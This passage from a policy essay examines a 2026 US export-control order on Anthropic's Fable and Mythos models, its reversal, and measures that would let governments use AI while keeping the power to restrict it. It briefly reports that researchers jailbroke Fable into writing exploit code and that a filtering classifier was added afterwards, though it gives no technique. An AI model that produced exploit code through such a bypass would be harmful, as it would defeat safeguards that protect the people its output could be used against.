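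Anthropic thought the order was out of proportion. The jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

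Customers complained mainly about lost security work. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test new defences. She warned they would now have less time to prepare before attackers caught up. She also thought a ban on foreign users could split security teams and push people towards less visible workarounds.

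Gloster was describing a period of experiments. None of the customers in that report described a service that had stopped, which is unsurprising because the two models had been out for only three days when they became unavailable, and Anthropic's other models kept running. No agency could have dismissed its staff or retired its old software in that time. The order showed that the government would restrict a frontier model its agencies wanted, but not what it would do about one they could not replace.

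Wanting a model does not seem to have made officials lenient. According to Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency, an early user of Mythos Preview, was pressing the administration for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The agency had seen how useful the technology was for breaking into computers, which gave it reason to keep using the technology while denying it to others.

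### Why the government lifted the order

Lutnick reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let more than 100 American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). On 30 June he ended the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

Organisations that defend important systems got their model back first, which fits an explanation based on dependence. That order fits the official explanation equally well, because trusted American organisations were also the least likely to pass the model to a foreign spy agency.

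The best-documented reason is that Anthropic added safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The official who spoke to Axios said the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had rejected earlier changes as not good enough.

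Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that Lutnick based his decision to lift the controls on such commitments and reserved the right to bring the controls back.

The fix may not have removed much danger. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. If that finding is right, either the original order was an overreaction or officials cared more about the promises than the classifier. Both sides had an interest in presenting the problem as solved.

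The weak legal basis may have encouraged a settlement. American export law treats giving a foreigner access to certain technology as an export. But Fable's users only send it questions and receive answers, and never see the model's code or weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but unclear. He points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

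A customer sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick gave way. Officials may have feared losing the case, but nothing in their published accounts indicates this.

There was also plenty of lobbying. Besides the executives, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick to explain the risk, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. Pressure on Anthropic was probably stronger. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to go public, and that investors would dislike the idea that the government could switch off its products at will.

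Rivalry with China helps explain why the government imposed the controls and why it lifted them. Lutnick imposed them to keep the models from Chinese military intelligence. When he lifted them, he wrote that the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American industry. But the administration was inconsistent about China. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, complained that the same bureau allowed companies to export advanced AI chips to China.

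*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suspected the order was punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as threats to national security (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). If the motive was punishment, the order is weak evidence of how the government would treat frontier AI in general.

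OpenAI's experience counts against that explanation. The administration had no comparable feud with OpenAI. Yet *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the company limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

The government seems most likely to have lifted the order because of a combination of new safeguards, Anthropic's promises and concern for the American industry. That concern is a kind of dependence on AI companies as a source of growth and national power. There is little sign that the government acted because its own services could not run without the models.

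### AI companies ask for limits

Governments that depend on investment tend to avoid rules that companies oppose, but leading AI companies have asked for rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the US Senate in May 2023 to require licences for the most capable models. Industry employees went further in July 2026, when 1,134 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked Washington for tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

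On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

They tried again on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe the proposals:

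- Amodei suggested that Congress require independent audits, place evaluators inside the companies, and give the government authority to block training or releases. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.
- Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each threshold.
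- Hassabis supported the British prime minister's call for an international agreement that humans must always control AI.

Amodei's waiting period would slow development noticeably without interrupting any government service. Suppose a company needs six months to produce each generation of models and cannot use the waiting period for other work. A wait of two or three months would increase the time per generation to eight or nine months. Over four years, the company would complete five or six generations instead of eight, and agencies could use the existing models throughout.

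VandeHei and Allen point out that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. This is weak evidence of unwillingness, because Congress rarely passes anything complicated in eleven weeks, an election fell within that period, and members had several bills pending. But if restraint still fails after the largest companies have asked for it, corporate opposition cannot be the whole explanation.

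The companies may want particular rules more than they want restraint. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford audits, but a small firm that adapts models for business customers may not be able to. Another motive, Berkowitz suggests, is that supporting safety may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, such as the ban Senator Sanders had proposed.

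In September, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily if they meant what they said. Anthropic has since made a modest sacrifice, delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks and postponing some releases.

Even Amodei argued that American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead and create a serious security risk. This limit on restraint does not depend on whether a benefits office uses AI.

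In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) criticizes the use of such reasoning to avoid regulation. He argues that it assumes a country can gain a lasting lead by dropping its safeguards. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any such lead would soon disappear. He also argues that clear rules can attract investment.

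The shrinking gap is a good argument against sacrificing safety for speed. It does not help Amodei's plan, because a country with a small lead can slow down only briefly before a rival overtakes it. Abiri's point supports rules that make models safer without delaying them much, or an agreement that also binds China.

### How to tell dependence from other reasons

If a government refuses to restrain AI, several explanations may fit. They make different predictions about what would change its mind.

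| Main reason for refusing | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Public services need AI | It resists shutdown orders more than training freezes, and relents once it has a fallback |
| Rivalry with China | It resists limits that bind only its own companies, but may accept a verified international agreement |
| Fear of losing investment | It resists measures that would lower share prices, even if its agencies hardly use AI |
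| Company lobbying | It changes its position when the companies change theirs |
| Doubt about the danger | It changes its position after a serious incident or an alarming test |
| Weak legal powers | It acts once the legislature has passed a suitable law |

More than one of these explanations may apply, and a minister has little reason to be candid about which matters most. The need to stay ahead of China is easier to defend in public than the decision to dismiss the people who used to do the work.

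Comparing agencies would help show whether dependence on AI makes governments oppose restraint. Suppose two benefits agencies use the same model for the same share of their claims, but only one has kept enough staff to work without it. If only the agency without enough staff opposes a shutdown bill, dependence is a good explanation. If both oppose it equally, the reason is probably something else.

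Countries could be compared in a similar way. A state that uses AI heavily but has no frontier developer has little investment to protect and no lead over China to lose. If such a state still opposed an international shutdown agreement, its services' dependence on AI would be a likely reason. If only countries with large AI companies objected, the more likely reason would be those companies.

The argument that regulation would make America lose its lead dates to 2022, according to Abiri, and Trump and Vice President Vance were both making it in early 2025. Most civilian agencies used little AI at the time, so dependence cannot explain where the argument came from, though it might explain why a later government kept using the argument after the evidence of danger became much stronger.

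The most direct evidence would be internal government records, such as agencies' comments on proposed laws, their requests for exemptions from orders, and the estimates they sometimes make of what would happen if a system stopped. If an agency estimated that a shutdown would leave 600,000 claims unpaid each month, and a minister then dropped the shutdown bill because of it, that would strongly support the fourth premise. The nearest public equivalent is the Pentagon's provision for exemptions where Claude had no viable alternative. But that provision could only delay the removal of one supplier's model, and it did not hinder a limit on frontier development.

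## Using AI in a crisis while keeping the power to restrict it

If claims at the invented benefits agency doubled to 2 million a month and it refused to use AI, its staff would still process only 400,000. After the seven months it takes to recruit and train more people, 11.2 million claims would be waiting. Many households would run out of money while they waited, and a government that had failed them might struggle to win support for any restrictions. Its officials would also be poorly placed to write rules for AI, which is part of Vaintrob's case for adopting it gradually. People who have never run a model have to take the developer's word for what it can do and how long a repair should take.

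If an agency rushes, then by the time the backlog is gone it may have lost the clerks who could replace the software. It may also struggle to afford the software, whereas an agency that had kept its clerks could turn down a bad price. Federal agencies in the United States got used to Claude at $1 per user. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that the October replacement for that deal charges by use, at 40% off, and that agencies are struggling with their dependence on promotional prices.

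Both arguments can be right, because one is about whether to use AI and the other is about what an agency gives up once it does. A government could use AI to handle the surge and still pay to keep the ability to stop using it.

| Measure | What it reduces | Example or proposal, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Supplier dependence | US federal deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
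| Models the state owns or runs | Supplier dependence and some progress dependence | Bulgaria's tax agency, the Dutch Vlam-chat |
| Trained staff and rehearsals | Technology dependence | British advice to plan for working on paper |
| Guaranteed use of a fixed model version | Progress dependence | A US contract clause that offers much less |
| Separate buyer and regulator | Conflicts of interest | A proposed AI office for Congress |

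### Several suppliers

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, had deals with all three companies in autumn 2026. OpenAI's deal runs through 2028, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). GSA also runs USAi, an AI platform for agencies. It began charging agencies for the platform in September, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

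Like the Pentagon's move to several suppliers, these deals make it easier to cope with losing one company, but they do less to limit cost. If claims at the hypothetical agency doubled, the AI would have to handle all the extra claims, so a usage-based bill would be 2.7 times as high, probably while tax revenue was falling.

The suppliers may also be less independent of each other than they look. Goodwin and Salem pointed out that Claude underlies products from Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. The blogger prue (2025) adds in *AI in Government* that leading models share much of their design and training data, and that most run on Nvidia chips. A fault in the chips' software could disable several models at once.

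Adding suppliers can even deepen an agency's reliance on the industry as a whole. If each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same year about once in 400 years. A budget director will reasonably question paying clerks to prepare for that. But a general shutdown order stops both suppliers on the same day, and the one-in-400 estimate doesn't include the chance of such an order. If the agency cuts its staff because the second supplier makes it feel safe, a shutdown will do more damage than it would have before.

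Something similar may have happened with computer chips. From the 1960s to the 1980s, as prue recounts, the Pentagon required that at least two plants be able to make its critical electronics. This protected it against the loss of one plant and helped build a strong chip industry, but it can't have reduced the armed forces' reliance on chips. Having more suppliers also means that more companies earn revenue from the government and would have reason to lobby against a general restriction.

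### Models the state owns or can run itself

A government can train its own model or run one whose weights are public. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for policymakers, notes that governments can build models through universities, state-owned companies or joint ventures.

Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency is extending a system based on the national model BgGPT to its central office and seven regional directorates, according to Digital Watch's *Bulgaria becomes first country to deploy a national AI model*. Staff use the system to search tax and social security law, and it runs only open-weight models on the agency's own hardware. In the Netherlands, eight ministries with about 26,500 civil servants signed up for Vlam-chat before its planned launch in 2026. NL Digital Government says the tool can write, summarise and translate, using European models in a government data centre. The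 ministries share the cost because hosting and developing it is expensive.

Simpler services may cost little to run. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services Are Viable and Affordable* (2026) found in practical experiments that such services could run on a government's own premises with a modest budget and modest computing power. Processing claims takes more of both. The hypothetical agency needs 84 copies of its model, which run on 672 chips and cost about $12 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip per hour.

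Owning chips works less well in a crisis. If claims doubled, a government that owns 672 chips would need 1,784 and would have to rent the rest, probably from the companies it was trying to avoid. It would do better to arrange the extra capacity beforehand, or to share machines with departments that could spare them for a few months.

A government that runs its own model can keep using a version that works without being forced to upgrade. But it may still need others for improvements. Ukraine's national model is an adaptation of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The telecoms company Kyivstar is paying for the work and will hand the result to the state, according to Digital State's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*. Ukraine can keep using that version whatever Google does, but it may not get a better one until Google improves Gemma.

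A government that relies on published model weights for upgrades might oppose limits on publishing the weights of powerful models, even if it accepted strict rules for commercial developers. A state that trained its own frontier model would have even more to lose from restraint, because a training freeze would stop its project.

Most governments running their own models seem to be thinking about privacy. Lambert (2025), a data scientist at Britain's trade department, worries in the post *Using self hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* that public AI tools could expose trade negotiations and personal data.

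### Staff who can work without AI

Only people or older software can take over after a general shutdown of AI. In October 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to plan how they would keep operating without their computer systems, on paper if necessary. The advice was about cyberattacks, but a benefits office would need much the same plan if its AI stopped. Agencies show little sign of rehearsing this for AI. The closest example may be the US Naval Academy, which resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015 because satellite navigation might fail.

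A rehearsal would have to use real claims, including difficult ones. An agency might turn off the AI in one office for two days a month and count how many claims the staff decided and how many they got wrong. This would give ministers a current estimate of how much they would lose by giving up the AI.

The cost of the reserve depends on what its members do when they aren't needed. If one trained person can decide 200 claims a month and costs $80,000 a year, a reserve of 1,500 people could decide 300,000 claims a month. At the invented agency's usual volume, a seven-month shutdown would create a backlog of 4.2 million claims, and the reserve would halve it to 2.1 million. Keeping the reserve idle between crises would cost $120 million a year. If its members had other government jobs and practised for a tenth of their time, it would cost about $12 million a year.

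The cheaper version has a weakness, because a recession or an epidemic may also overload the departments where the reserve staff usually work. A finance ministry will also be tempted to cut the reserve in years without a crisis. Setting a legal minimum and publishing the rehearsal results would at least make the cut visible.

Vaintrob suggests preparing teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow in a crisis. These teams could stop an agency from buying something dangerous in a hurry, but they couldn't help it decide claims by hand.

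### Keeping the same model version

Agencies often have to change models because the supplier retires the old one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agency that expects this every year or two gets used to needing a successor. If it could be sure of keeping its current version, it would have less reason to fear a halt to training that still let existing models run. It could also return to an older model if regulators withdrew the newest one.

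The US government has secured only weaker terms. A GSA contract clause that took effect on 19 October requires suppliers to make reasonable efforts to offer a new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Those periods have not changed since the first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The overlap gives an agency time to test the replacement but no right to refuse it.

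The duty is weaker still if the contractor sells a product based on another company's model. The contractor then has to pass on the retirement notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor when one is available. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, had argued that its members can be responsible only for what they control. That is fair to the contractors, but it means the agency can't hold anyone to a longer commitment.

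A real guarantee would require the developer to keep a version running for, say, five years, and to give the government a copy of the weights if the developer went bankrupt. GSA's proposed contract clause has moved away from this, as the June draft stated that contractors need not disclose model weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to keep running them for customers.

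At the end of a contract, the supplier must delete any model it customised for the government unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that forgot to give this direction could lose a model its staff had spent years adjusting.

Keeping an old model also means keeping its faults. If somebody finds a way to make it leak personal data, the agency will want the supplier to change it, and may then have to test it again. The model might also turn out to be dangerous. A guarantee should therefore bind the supplier but not the state. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause preserves the government's right to suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems.

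Using that right could still be expensive. If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke it, the supplier has to pay for removing the system only up to 25% of the value of the order. On a $10 million order, the agency would have to pay any removal costs above $2.5 million. If the government ended the contract because of a new law, it would presumably pay the full cost.

### Separating the buyer from the regulator

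GSA negotiates discounts with AI companies, writes the safeguards in their contracts and charges agencies for its USAi platform. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that GSA also offers to handle purchasing and testing for agencies. An official whose success depends on agencies using the platform has some reason not to search thoroughly for its faults.

The Commerce Department's testing centre is separate from GSA, but both answer to the president. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) therefore proposes a research office that answers only to Congress. Each party would have its own experts there, and some staff would be shared. Congress used to have a similar office, the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year when legislators closed it in 1995. Specialists in frontier AI would probably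 cost more.

Regulators who are separated from the government's AI users may miss things those users learn. The NSA pushed for controls on Anthropic's models after seeing how well the technology could break into computers. A separate regulator might have noticed this ability later, so it would need access to government users' test results and incident reports. It would also need an estimate of how long an agency could manage without a model, preferably from someone who was not involved in buying it.

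### Asking the legislature first

O'Keefe's main proposal is that Congress should approve the riskiest government uses of AI before they begin. It would work like this:

1. Congress lists protected uses, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home.
2. A law forbids AI in those uses by default, with exceptions for narrow systems and for testing. Officials and suppliers who deliberately break it face penalties.
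3. The president sends Congress a detailed plan for a particular system, with test results, safeguards and a list of who may use it.
4. Congress negotiates changes and passes an ordinary law permitting that system, perhaps with an expiry date.

Under the ban, gridlock in Congress would stop a government AI system rather than let it continue. Today, opponents of such a system would have to pass a law to stop it, and probably find two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Under O'Keefe's scheme, the president would need the votes in Congress to use it. Critics worry that a divided Congress would block useful systems along with dangerous ones. O'Keefe concedes that this concern is reasonable but thinks that automating the executive branch without more oversight would be disastrous.

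Goodwin and Salem prefer narrower laws, such as a ban on buying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. They cite a 2019 law that restricted federal purchases from certain Chinese companies. Such a ban spares Congress from judging each system, but it cannot cover uses nobody has thought of.

O'Keefe is more concerned with abuse of power than with dependence, so the scheme would cover police and intelligence work during unrest but probably not benefits offices. It also restricts the government's use of AI but not companies' development of it. It could still slow the growth of dependence if Congress extended it to essential services and rejected any plan without a tested fallback.

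If Congress examined and approved an AI system before a crisis, the agency would probably still be allowed to use it during one, and would have less reason to buy an untested system in a panic. The limits attached to the approval would be much less likely to last. One Congress cannot bind the next, and gridlock tends to disappear in an emergency. The Senate passed the main pandemic relief bill of March 2020 by 96 votes to none. Vaintrob warns that agencies drop burdensome safeguards when they lack the capacity to comply, especially in a crisis. California did this in 2020 when it suspended eligibility checks that federal rules still required. But New Orleans did not relax its facial recognition rules after a terrorist attack.

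O'Keefe compares the default ban to the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally forbids using soldiers to enforce the law at home. But the Insurrection Act lets a president use them to suppress serious disorder without a new vote in Congress. If an AI law had a similar exception, a president could set the ban aside during the kind of unrest in which legislators might most want a say.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them briefly, then made 14 permanent in March 2006. One of the remaining two, which let investigators demand business records, did not lapse until 2020.

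An emergency provision written in advance might work better. It could let an agency expand an approved system for 60 days, with longer use requiring a vote by Congress. The agency would need enough trained staff to take the work back on day 61. Otherwise, Congress would have to choose between renewing the permission and stopping people's payments.
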